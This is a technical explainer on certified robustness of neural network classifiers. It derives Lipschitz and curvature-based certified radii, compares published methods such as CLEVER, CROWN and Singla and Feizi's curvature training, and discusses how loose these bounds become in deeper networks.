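# Certifying neural network robustness with bounds on how fast the gradient changes

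## Robustness certificates, Lipschitz constants and the change of the gradient

A robustness certificate is a proven distance around one input to a classifier, usually a neural network, within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Certificates are needed because of adversarial examples, which differ from an ordinary image or recording by too little for a person to notice but receive a different label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deliberate search finds such perturbations with fairly little computation but they rarely turn up by chance, so testing a network on noisy inputs reveals little about them. Defences shown only to withstand known attacks often fail later, because people develop better attacks. A certificate is a theorem about one network at one input, and it makes no assumption about the attack.

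Many certificates are based on the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. A smaller line of work also uses the gradient at the input and a proven bound on how fast that gradient can change. Singla and Feizi (2020) gave the first proven bounds of this kind for deep networks in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. The extra information can increase the certified distance considerably, but only if the bound on the gradient's change is reasonably tight, which is hard to achieve for networks with more than a few layers.

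### Perturbations, margins and the distance to the boundary

A perturbation δ is a vector with one entry for each number in the input, and its size depends on the norm. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation of l-infinity size 0.01 and l2 size 0.28. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives a perturbation of size 0.28 in both norms. The l2 size is at most √d times the l-infinity size, where d is the number of entries. An l2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of r/√d, which is r/28 on MNIST.

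The classifier computes one score per class and answers with the highest. For the correct class y and a rival class i, the margin function is the difference of their scores:

m(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x)

There is one such function per rival, and the network answers correctly while all of them are positive. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. With several rivals, it is the smallest of the radii found for each. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) instead subtract the correct score from the rival's, so a negative value means a correct answer and the minus signs in their formulas move accordingly.

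The exact distance to the boundary is the length of the shortest δ for which m(x + δ) = 0 for some rival. Finding it is a nonconvex problem. A search may find a point on the boundary, which gives an upper bound on the distance, but it cannot in general prove that no closer point exists. In networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, x), each neuron is either off or linear, so a solver can treat the problem as a set of linear constraints plus one on/off variable per neuron. This is still NP-complete. In 2018 Weng, Zhang and colleagues reported in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that solving it for one input to a network of a few hundred neurons can take up to a few hours. Smooth activations lack this on/off structure, and Entesari and colleagues regard the exact distance as effectively out of reach for them. A lower bound is still practical to compute. An input with a small certified radius, or none,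 may well be safe even though the method failed to prove it.

Papers usually summarise a network by its certified accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Correctness has to be checked against the test labels because, as Brau and colleagues note, a certificate proves only that the network's answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong.

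### The Lipschitz certificate

The margin function has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant proper, but any larger number also satisfies the inequality, and a proven upper bound is all that a certificate needs. Setting x′ = x + δ gives

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m(x)/L, which is called the Lipschitz certificate. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives it in the two-class form |f(x)|/L, where the sign of f gives the predicted class. For example, if the margin is 3 and the Lipschitz constant is 6, the certified radius is 0.5.

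Weng and colleagues derive the same result another way for a differentiable margin. By the mean value theorem, the change in m from x to x + δ equals the inner product of δ and the gradient at some point on the line between them. Hölder's inequality bounds that product by the norm of the gradient times the norm of δ, so L is the largest gradient norm anywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) sets this out for convex domains. The gradient is measured in the dual norm, which is l2 for l2 perturbations and the sum of absolute entries for l-infinity ones. If only the constant of the whole score vector is known, and not that of the margin, the certificate of Brau and colleagues divides by a further factor of √2 in the l2 case and 2 in the l-infinity case.

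The remaining difficulty is computing L. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of that matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. In l2 this is the largest singular value. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector converges to the direction of greatest stretch. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network, but it is usually far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this problem because it is built so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The product is therefore at most 1, and computing the certificate takes a single forward pass.

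### Why one slope for the whole space is pessimistic

Even with the exact value of L, the Lipschitz certificate can be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. The two are equal only if the margin falls at its steepest possible rate all the way from the input to the boundary. Brau and colleagues explain this geometrically. The true distance has a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere, whereas the score of a 1-Lipschitz network has a gradient of length at most 1. Wherever the score's gradient is shorter than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate underestimates the distance.

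A one-variable example shows the size of the effect. Let m(x) = tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and crosses zero at x = 0. At the input x = 2, the true distance to the boundary is 2. The margin there is 0.964 and the steepest slope of the curve, at the centre, is 1, so the Lipschitz certificate is 0.964, less than half the true distance. The certificate is this small because it assumes the steepest slope all the way from the input to the boundary, while the curve is that steep only near the boundary and has a slope of about 0.07 at x = 2.

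A certificate can assume a smaller rate of change in two ways. The first is to use the anchored Lipschitz constant of Entesari and colleagues, which fixes one of the two compared points at the input and lets only the other vary. For tanh at x = 2, this constant is under 0.582, which raises the certified radius from 0.964 to at least 1.65. The second is to start from the slope at the input and limit how fast it can grow. The slope of tanh is 0.07 at x = 2 and changes by at most 0.77 per unit of distance, so it cannot reach 1 within 1.2 units. Over the whole 0.964 that the Lipschitz certificate covers, the slope therefore stays below 1, the value that the certificate assumes, and some of the margin is left at that distance. A curvature certificate uses this remaining margin to certify a larger radius, which it computes from the margin, the margin's gradient at the input and a bound on how fast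 that gradient changes.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, find that bounding the change of the gradient helps most where the gradient at the input is much smaller than the global Lipschitz constant L and the cap on its change is moderate. Where the gradient is already close to L, the curvature bound offers no improvement over the plain Lipschitz bound. The slope that the curvature bound allows also grows with distance from the input and eventually exceeds L. From there the curvature bound loosens faster than the Lipschitz bound, which eventually becomes the tighter of the two.

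### The gradient Lipschitz constant, and why ReLU has none

The gradient ∇m(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of the margin with respect to each entry of the input. Backpropagation computes it cheaply. If a function has several outputs, their gradients form the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a single output such as m. The gradient Lipschitz constant, or curvature constant, is the smallest K for which

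‖∇m(x) − ∇m(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. As with L, any larger number is still a valid bound. If m has second derivatives everywhere, then in l2 the constant K is the largest operator norm that the Hessian takes at any input, and since the Hessian is symmetric, that norm is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For a function with several outputs the second derivative is an unwieldy array with three indices, and Entesari and colleagues sidestep it by bounding the change in the Jacobian directly.

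For a function of one variable, K is the fastest rate at which the slope changes. The slope of tanh is near 0 far to the left, rises to 1 at x = 0 and falls back towards 0 on the right. It changes fastest at about x = ±0.66, at a rate of 0.77. The slope of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), always increases, from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right. It changes fastest at x = 0, at a rate of 0.25. Singla and Feizi derive the constants for softplus, sigmoid and tanh; the other two rows follow from the definitions.

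| Activation | Largest slope | Fastest change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| softplus | 1 | 0.25 |
| sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| tanh | 1 | 0.770 |
| ELU with α = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1 | no finite value |

Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, so a network's weights can absorb the difference between their two rows, and the figures do not rank the activations. A wrong entry still matters, because the errors multiply from layer to layer. Luo and colleagues found an earlier paper that bounded the slope of the sigmoid by 1 rather than 1/4, which is valid but four times too loose at every layer.

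No finite K bounds how fast the slope of ReLU changes, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Between the inputs −t and t, the slope changes by 1 over a distance of 2t, and the ratio 1/(2t) grows without limit as t shrinks. A ReLU network has the same problem, since its margin is piecewise linear and the gradient on one piece puts no limit on the gradient on the next. Replacing ReLU with a very sharp softplus does not help much. The function log(1 + e^(βx))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its curvature constant, β/4, grows too.

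Curvature certificates need smooth activations, meaning activations whose derivative is itself Lipschitz. These need not have a second derivative everywhere. Entesari and colleagues give the example of ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. With α = 1, ELU has a Lipschitz slope but no second derivative at 0. Any other value of α makes the slope jump there. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi instead certify with a quadratic function that lies below the margin throughout a ball around the input. This does not give ReLU a curvature constant.

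### Other methods, and bounds that are only estimates

Alternatives to curvature certificates include methods that never compute a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Linear relaxation, of which CROWN is the best-known example, encloses each activation between two straight lines over the range of values that can reach it, and carries these bounds through the network. Branch and bound splits the region around the input into pieces and bounds each piece separately, splitting again until the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the network is robust there. Linear relaxation combines well with branch and bound, and curvature can also supply the bounds on the pieces. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a scheme for controllers, in which tighter bounds eliminate more pieces but take slightly more computation per piece.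 Randomized smoothing, another alternative, predicts by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and has its own curvature bound.

A certified radius is guaranteed only if the constants used to compute it are proven bounds. CLEVER, the robustness score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), samples gradients at random points near the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest one. If the estimate falls below the true maximum, the computed radius is too large and an adversarial example may lie inside it. Weng and colleagues extended the score to curvature by sampling Hessian norms in the same way. Their formula is proven, but the resulting radius is not guaranteed because the constant in the formula is still an estimate. On a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, the curvature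 score was higher than the Lipschitz score for 82% of images when the competing class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when it was a random class. This fits the warning that gradient information does not always help, though comparing two estimates proves nothing about either radius.

### Two ways of counting the orders

Papers number these certificates in two incompatible ways, so a "first-order certificate" may be based on either a Lipschitz constant or curvature. Weng and colleagues call the score from a Lipschitz constant first-order and the score from the Hessian second-order, as do Singla and Feizi, and Levine and colleagues. Entesari and colleagues call a certificate that uses only the Lipschitz constant zeroth-order, because it evaluates no derivative at the input, and one that uses the gradient first-order. Entesari and Fazlyab use this newer numbering, as does *Learning Robust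 Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

The term "second-order" is also ambiguous. Singla and Feizi use it for a bound on the Hessian, while Entesari and Fazlyab use it for evaluating the Hessian at the input and bounding how fast the Hessian changes, which requires a third derivative. The names "Lipschitz certificate" and "curvature certificate" avoid this ambiguity because they are based on which constant is used to compute the radius, regardless of how the orders are counted.

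## The certified radius from a gradient and a curvature bound

For each rival class, a curvature certificate needs the margin m = m(x), the length of the margin's gradient at the input, g = ‖∇m(x)‖, and the curvature constant K. A forward pass through the network gives m, and a backward pass gives g. Proving the value of K for a real network is a separate and harder problem, and the derivation takes K as given. L is still the Lipschitz constant of the margin.

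### Deriving the radius

Suppose a perturbation δ of length r moves the input in a straight line from x to x + δ. The total change in the margin is the sum of its slopes along that line:

m(x + δ) = m(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tδ)·δ dt

Each gradient in the integral equals the gradient at x plus whatever has changed since:

m(x + δ) = m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ + ∫₀¹ (∇m(x + tδ) − ∇m(x))·δ dt

The product ∇m(x)·δ cannot fall below −gr, a value it takes only when δ points straight against the gradient. For the remaining integral, consider the point a fraction t of the way along the line. Its distance from x is tr, so the gradient there differs from the gradient at x by at most Ktr, and multiplying by δ gives at most Ktr². The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which leaves at most Kr²/2 in total. Therefore

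m(x + δ) ≥ m − gr − Kr²/2

The right-hand side starts at m and falls as r grows. It reaches zero at the positive root of the quadratic, which is the certified radius:

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K

Entesari and colleagues prove the formula this way. The proof uses no second derivatives, so it also covers networks with the ELU activation. It compares the gradient along the line only with the gradient at x, so an anchored curvature constant is enough.

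For the tanh curve at x = 2, where m = 0.964, g = 0.071 and K = 0.770, the formula gives a radius of 1.49. The Lipschitz certificate gave 0.964 and the true distance is 2. Anchoring the curvature constant at x = 2 lowers it to about 0.497 and raises the radius to 1.83.

An equivalent form of the formula shows more clearly how the radius depends on K:

r = 2m / (g + √(g² + 2Km))

As K goes to 0, the radius approaches m/g. This is the exact distance to the boundary when the margin is linear, a case that Brau and colleagues describe as trivially certifiable. If the gradient at the input is zero, the radius is √(2m/K). Overestimating K by a factor of 100 shrinks the radius by at most a factor of 10, whereas overestimating L by the same factor makes the Lipschitz certificate 100 times smaller. A small K doesn't by itself imply a large radius, because dividing every score by ten also divides m,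 g and K by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

Only downward bending of the margin can bring the boundary closer. If the Hessian exists, a bound on its most negative eigenvalue can therefore replace K, and this bound is sometimes much smaller. Singla and Feizi bound the smallest and largest eigenvalues separately, so their method provides this bound.

The same reasoning also limits how far away the boundary can be. A step of length r straight against the gradient lowers the margin by at least gr − Kr²/2. If g² is at least 2Km, the margin must reach zero by the distance

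(g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K

Entesari and colleagues call this an attack certificate because it proves, without running an attack, that an adversarial example exists. With m = 1, g = 1 and K = 0.4, the true distance lies between 0.85 and 1.38. With K = 4 there is no such upper limit, because 2Km = 8 exceeds g² = 1.

### Other norms and several rivals

The derivation works for any of the usual norms if g is the dual norm of the gradient and K bounds how much the gradient can change, also in the dual norm, per unit of distance in the perturbation's norm.

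Most methods for proving K work in l2. Entesari and Fazlyab restate a version of the bound that accepts an l2 curvature constant for l-infinity perturbations. For a margin, it guarantees that changing each of d inputs by at most ε leaves at least

m − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ − Kdε²/2

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute entries. The factor d appears because such a perturbation can have an l2 length of ε√d. On MNIST it multiplies the curvature term by 784. The resulting radius is still never smaller than the one from computing an l2 radius and dividing it by 28. The two are equal if the gradient has the same size at every pixel, and the direct version is better if the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels.

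With several rival classes, each rival has its own margin, gradient and curvature constant, and the certified radius is the smallest of the resulting radii. Ten classes require nine margin gradients per image and 45 curvature constants, one for each pair of classes. If the curvature constants hold for every input, they need to be computed only once per network. A Lipschitz certificate can also use separate constants. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a method that computes a margin Lipschitz constant for each competing class. If all rivals share one Lipschitz constant, the runner-up always has the smallest Lipschitz radius. The runner-up need not have the smallest curvature radius, because a rival with a larger margin may also have a much steeper gradient.

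### The 2018 extension of CLEVER

The formula first appeared in the work in which Weng and colleagues extended the CLEVER score from slopes to curvature. They assumed a twice differentiable margin and used the Taylor expansion

m(x + δ) = m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian at some point on the line from x to x + δ. Their theorem takes a to be the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in a ball of radius R around x, and guarantees the radius

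min( (−g + √(g² + 2am)) / a , R )

The curvature bound a can be much smaller than a global K because it is a maximum over a ball instead of the whole input space. The certified radius must be capped at R because a bounds the Hessian only inside the ball. For tanh at x = 2 and R = 1, the Hessian norm in the ball is at most 0.640, and the uncapped formula gives a radius of 1.63. But the curvature rises to 0.770 outside the ball, so the theorem guarantees a radius of only 1. A larger ball raises the cap but may also raise a.

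The printed theorem mistakenly defines g using the same norm for the gradient as for the perturbation. Its proof applies Hölder's inequality, which requires the dual norm. The two norms coincide in l2, and Weng and colleagues ran their curvature experiments only in l2, so the error does not affect their results. In l-infinity, the printed version would give a radius that is far too large. For example, if a linear margin over 784 pixels equals 1 and every entry of its gradient is 0.1, the printed version would divide the margin by the largest entry, 0.1, and give a radius of 10. Dividing by the sum of the entries, 78.4, gives the correct radius of 0.013. The version published by Entesari and colleagues in 2024 uses the dual norm throughout.

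### Why a sampled Hessian norm gives only a score

Weng and colleagues could only estimate *a*. For each image, they drew 100 batches of 200 random points from the ball, computed the Hessian norm at each point by power iteration, and estimated the maximum from these samples. To estimate the maximum slope, the original CLEVER procedure keeps the largest slope in each batch, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these values, and takes the distribution's finite upper endpoint as the maximum.

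Their seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR had a validation accuracy of 72.6%. For comparison, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small adversarial perturbation. The table gives average l2 values for three choices of rival class.

| Rival class | Lipschitz score | Curvature score | Images with a higher curvature score | Distance found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
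| runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

On the images where the curvature score was higher, the average increase was 58% for the runner-up class, 68% for a random class and 44% for the least likely class. Yet the average over all images for the runner-up rose only from 0.024 to 0.026, which suggests that most of the gains were on images with small scores. Weng and colleagues inferred that the two scores agree because their averages are close. Both averages are well below the distances that the attack found, as a lower bound should be, but averages cannot show whether the score exceeded the true distance on some images.

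In the original CLEVER experiments, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the l2 Lipschitz score sometimes exceeded the distance to an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which a true certificate cannot do. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, this happened on 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% when it was random, and 15% when it was the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, it happened on at most 4% of images.

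Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, summed up the objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each input value to one of 255 levels, in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The gradient is then zero except at the jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump. CLEVER therefore gives the network a high score, as if its output were constant, though it is about as easy to fool as before. Replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps makes the function Lipschitz, as CLEVER requires, but the samples still miss the steep parts.

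Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for the network's own designers, who know about the rounding step and can treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network by reducing the images from 8 bits per colour channel to 3. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the masking had not inflated it. This answers the objection about rounding but not the general one, since a network may have steep or sharply curved regions that nobody knows about.

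A function's maximum curvature can be harder to find by sampling than its maximum slope. The slope of a sharp softplus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, is close to its maximum of 1 for nearly all positive inputs, so a few samples are enough to find it. Its curvature is close to zero except in a narrow strip around x = 0, where it peaks at β/4. Such peaks are even harder to find in high dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 entries, and about 95% of points drawn uniformly from an l2 ball in that many dimensions lie in the outermost 0.1% of its radius, so sampling can easily miss a peak closer to the center.

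Sampled estimates are still often close. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's Lipschitz estimates with constants from a validated method and finds them almost always slightly lower, by about 1% on average. A constant that is 1% too low makes the Lipschitz radius 1% too large. Some errors were large. During the training of one ReLU network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER put the constant at about 127 at one epoch and below 4 at all the others, and the validated method showed that the 127 was wrong. This error was safe because it would only have made the radius smaller, but nothing in CLEVER's output indicated that the estimate was wrong.

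In 2020, Singla and Feizi replaced the estimate with a proven bound. They find the radius by convex optimisation over the margin function itself instead of using the closed form, and the eigenvalue bounds ensure that the problem is convex.

### When the curvature certificate is larger

The two certificates come from two lower bounds on the margin at distance r. The Lipschitz bound, m − Lr, is a straight line. The curvature bound, m − gr − Kr²/2, is a parabola that starts at the same height and falls more gently at first if g is less than L. They meet again where gr + Kr²/2 = Lr, at the distance

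2(L − g)/K

Up to that distance the curvature bound is the higher of the two, and beyond it the Lipschitz bound is. Let r₀ = m/L be the Lipschitz radius, where the straight line reaches zero. If the parabola is still at or above zero there, the curvature radius is at least r₀. This happens exactly when

r₀ ≤ 2(L − g)/K

Put differently, the curvature bound allows an average slope of g + Kr₀/2 over the distance r₀, and the curvature certificate is at least as large whenever that average does not exceed L. Entesari and Fazlyab give the same threshold for a slightly different question, namely which bound on a network's output is tighter at a fixed distance. Entesari and colleagues write it as a limit on the curvature. Substituting m/L for r₀ gives that limit as

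K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m

In an invented case with m = 1, g = 1 and L = 4, the Lipschitz radius is 0.25 and the limit on K is 2 × 4 × 3 / 1 = 24.

| K | Distance where the bounds cross | Lipschitz radius | Curvature radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

With K = 4, the curvature certificate is twice as large as the Lipschitz certificate. With K = 40, it is a fifth smaller than the Lipschitz certificate, even though it uses more information about the input. Reducing K below 4 has a limited effect because the curvature radius can never exceed m/g, which is 1 here. The gain over the Lipschitz certificate is therefore at most a factor of L/g, which is why inputs with a small gradient benefit most.

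The condition is easier to meet when r₀ is small, which may also explain part of the pattern in the CLEVER experiments. The runner-up has the smallest margin of any rival, and its Lipschitz score was about half that of the other two classes. The curvature score was higher than the Lipschitz score more often for the runner-up than for the other two. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the least likely class had the largest average Lipschitz score but did better on curvature than a random class did.

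Training can make a network satisfy the condition. Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on its curvature bound, and report that the condition then held at every test point. This result reflects the training more than a general property of networks. The penalty acted directly on the curvature bound but not on the Lipschitz bound, which favours the curvature certificate when the two are compared.

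### Using both bounds at once

Someone who has computed both radii can keep the larger one. Entesari and Fazlyab do the equivalent for bounds on a network's output, taking the smallest of several upper bounds at a given distance, including one that uses the third derivative. For a margin, combining the two limits on the slope before adding up the loss in margin can give a larger radius than either limit alone. The calculation here is an illustration derived from the inequalities above, not a published certificate.

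At distance t from the input, the curvature constant limits the slope to g + Kt and the Lipschitz constant limits it to L. Both limits hold, so the slope is at most

min(L, g + Kt)

The allowed slope rises from g until it reaches L at the distance (L − g)/K, and stays at L from there on. By that point the margin can have lost at most (L² − g²)/(2K). If this is more than m, the curvature limit alone decides the radius and the earlier formula still applies. Otherwise, the rest of the margin runs out at rate L, and the combined radius is

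r = m/L + (L − g)²/(2LK)

In the invented case with K = 24, the allowed slope rises from 1 to 4 over the first 0.125 units. The average over that stretch is 2.5, so the margin loses at most 0.3125. The remaining 0.6875 lasts for another 0.172 units at a slope of 4. The combined radius is about 0.297, compared with 0.25 from either certificate alone. Combining them takes almost no extra computation, because all four numbers are already available.

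No certificate that uses only m, g, L and K can guarantee a radius larger than the combined one. A function of one variable can start with margin m and fall at the rate min(L, g + Kt), where t is the distance from the input. This function satisfies the bounds L and K and reaches zero exactly at the combined radius.

When there are several rivals, choosing the better method for each one before taking the minimum can certify a larger radius than using the same method for all of them. Suppose two rivals both have L = 4 and K = 4. Rival A has m = 1 and g = 1, which gives a Lipschitz radius of 0.25 and a curvature radius of 0.5. Rival B has m = 1.5 and g = 4, which gives a Lipschitz radius of 0.375 and a curvature radius of 0.323. Using one method for both rivals certifies 0.25 with the Lipschitz constant or 0.323 with curvature. Choosing the better method for each gives 0.5 for A and 0.375 for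 B, which certifies 0.375.

The combined radius exceeds the Lipschitz radius whenever g is less than L and K is finite, so even a poor curvature bound improves the certificate slightly. When the allowed slope reaches L before the margin runs out, the improvement is inversely proportional to K. In the invented case, it is 0.047 at K = 24, 0.028 at K = 40 and only 0.001 at K = 1,000.

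## Three and four layers: a looser bound and training to reduce it

A curvature certificate requires a proven value of K, and a useful value gets harder to prove with every layer. Singla and Feizi count layers by weight matrices, so their two-layer network has one hidden layer and their four-layer network has three. Their general bound is valid at any depth and depends only on the weights, but for ordinarily trained networks with three or four layers it is so loose that the certified radius is almost zero. They addressed this by including the bound in the training loss.

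### The Hessian as a sum over layers

Let z_k be the vector of values entering the activation σ in layer k. The first layer computes z₁ = W₁x + b₁ from the input x, and each later layer computes z_k = W_k σ(z_{k−1}) + b_k. The last of the N layers has no activation, so z_N is the vector of class scores. The margin is w·σ(z_{N−1}) plus a constant, where w is the row of W_N for the correct class minus the row for the rival.

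By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin is a product of weight matrices with the activation slopes σ′ between them. The weights are constants, so only the slopes change with x. Differentiating again with the product rule gives one term per hidden layer, in which the second derivative σ″ takes the place of that layer's slope:

∇²m(x) = Σ B_kᵀ diag(F_k σ″(z_k)) B_k, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

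B_k is the Jacobian of z_k with respect to the input. F_k is a row vector holding the derivative of the margin with respect to each neuron's output in layer k, and each of its entries multiplies the σ″ of the same neuron. For a small step δ in the input, the term for layer k adds up

F_kj σ″(z_kj) (B_k δ)_j²

over the neurons j of that layer. The step moves neuron j by (B_k δ)_j, the activation bends in proportion to the square of that movement, and F_kj is the rate at which the bend reaches the margin.

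### From one input to every input

This formula is exact, but it gives the Hessian at a single input, and K has to hold at every input. Singla and Feizi therefore bound each factor separately. Let c be the largest slope of the activation and h the largest absolute value of its second derivative. For the sigmoid, c is 0.25 and h is 0.096. The norm of the term for layer k is at most h‖B_k‖² times the largest absolute value of any entry in F_k.

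A recursion from the input forwards bounds ‖B_k‖ by a number r_k:

r₁ = ‖W₁‖, and r_k = c ‖W_k‖ r_{k−1}

The first weight matrix multiplies the length of a change in the input by at most ‖W₁‖. Each later layer applies an activation, which multiplies the length by at most c, and then another weight matrix, which multiplies it by at most that matrix's norm. The product of these factors is the standard bound on the Lipschitz constant of the first k layers.

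A second recursion runs from the output backwards and bounds the entries of F_k by those of a row vector S_k:

S_{N−1} = |w|, and S_k = c S_{k+1} |W_{k+1}|

Here |·| takes the absolute value of each entry. A neuron in the last hidden layer affects the margin only through its own weight in w, but an earlier neuron affects it along many paths through the later layers. The recursion adds up the sizes of the effects along these paths as though they all changed the margin in the same direction.

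Together the two recursions give the global bound

K = h Σ r_k² max_j S_kj

With three layers it has two terms:

K = h ‖W₁‖² max_j (c |w| |W₂|)_j + h c² ‖W₁‖² ‖W₂‖² max_j |w_j|

Since w depends on the pair of classes, K does too, but it doesn't depend on the image.

### Where the bound becomes loose

With two layers, the sum has a single term, h ‖W₁‖² max_j |w_j|, and neither recursion goes beyond its starting value. Each layer beyond the second adds slack to the bound in several places.

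The product of norms makes this bound loose, just as it does a Lipschitz bound. Suppose W₁ stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the others unchanged, and W₂ does the same to a different direction. Applied one after the other, they stretch nothing more than tenfold, but the product of their norms is 100. K contains the square of r_k, so this tenfold overestimate makes the term 100 times too large.

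Taking absolute values ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms. The hidden layers in these experiments have 1,024 neurons, so each neuron in the first of two hidden layers affects the margin through 1,024 paths. If the paths had equal sizes and random signs, their sum would typically be 32 times smaller than the sum of their absolute values. The bound depends on the largest sum over all neurons in the layer, and with cancellation even that would usually be about nine times smaller than the value used in the bound.

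The activation derivatives add further slack because the bound uses the worst-case values of c and h independently. The sigmoid's slope is greatest at zero, where its second derivative vanishes, so a layer cannot maximise both its own term in the sum, which needs a large σ″, and the other terms, which need a large σ′. A chain of single tanh neurons with every weight equal to 1 isolates this effect, because it has no cancellation or misaligned directions. Chains of one, two and three neurons compute tanh(x), tanh(tanh(x)) and tanh(tanh(tanh(x))).

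| Layers | Bound K | True curvature constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 1.25 |

To gauge how loose the bound K is on real networks, Singla and Feizi compared it with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found on MNIST test images. Without special training, the gap between the two grew considerably with depth. The bound may be less loose than this gap suggests, because the test images cover a tiny part of the input space and the curvature may be higher elsewhere.

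### The collapse on ordinarily trained networks

This severely weakens the certificate. Singla and Feizi trained three sigmoid networks on MNIST in the ordinary way, and each classified about 98.4% of test images correctly. They computed radii with their own convex-optimisation certificate and, for comparison, with CROWN-general, the version of CROWN that accepts activations other than ReLU.

| Layers | Mean curvature radius | Mean CROWN radius | Certified accuracy at 0.5, curvature |
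|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 54.17% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 0% |

The curvature certificate is 1.7 times as large as CROWN's with two layers but 43 times smaller with four. CROWN proves an average radius of 0.195 for the four-layer network, so the network is much more robust than the curvature certificate shows. When the curvature bound K is this large, the gradient hardly affects the radius, which is close to √(2m/K), where m is the margin. If the three- and four-layer networks have similar margins, the 15-fold drop in radius between them means that K grew more than 200-fold. CROWN's radius fell by only about a fifth over the same step. CROWN bounds each neuron over the values that can occur near the image, whereas K has to cover the worst case over all inputs.

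The drop from two layers to three reflects both the added depth and a change in the bound. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi use a tighter bound that treats the most positive and most negative eigenvalues separately, but from three layers on they use the general K. Comparing three layers with four gives cleaner evidence of the effect of depth because both use the same formula.

One way to tighten the bound is to bound the derivatives only near the image. On an ordinarily trained two-layer network, this raised the mean radius from 0.501 to 0.585. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi used the largest slope and second derivative that any neuron in any layer could reach in a local region, and found no significant improvement. This is unsurprising because, among thousands of neurons, a few are likely to have derivatives near their worst-case values, and shrinking the region doesn't change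 the weight norms.

### Training against the bound

A network can instead learn weights for which K is small. Singla and Feizi add K to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + γK

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label, and γ sets the weight on curvature. Standard software already provided gradients for every operation in K except the operator norm, so they derived that one themselves. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of Wv, so that Wv = ‖W‖u. Then ‖W‖ = uᵀWv, and a small change in the entry W_ij changes the norm by u_i v_j times as much. The gradient of the norm is therefore the matrix uvᵀ. The vectors u and v also shift when W changes, but they already maximise uᵀWv, so their shift has no first-order effect on the norm.

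Power iteration finds u and v, but running it to convergence at every training step would be slow. Because the weights change little between steps, Singla and Feizi keep the previous vectors and apply one iteration to them, as earlier work on generative networks had done. This is good enough for training, but the final certificate needs the converged norm because stopping early underestimates it.

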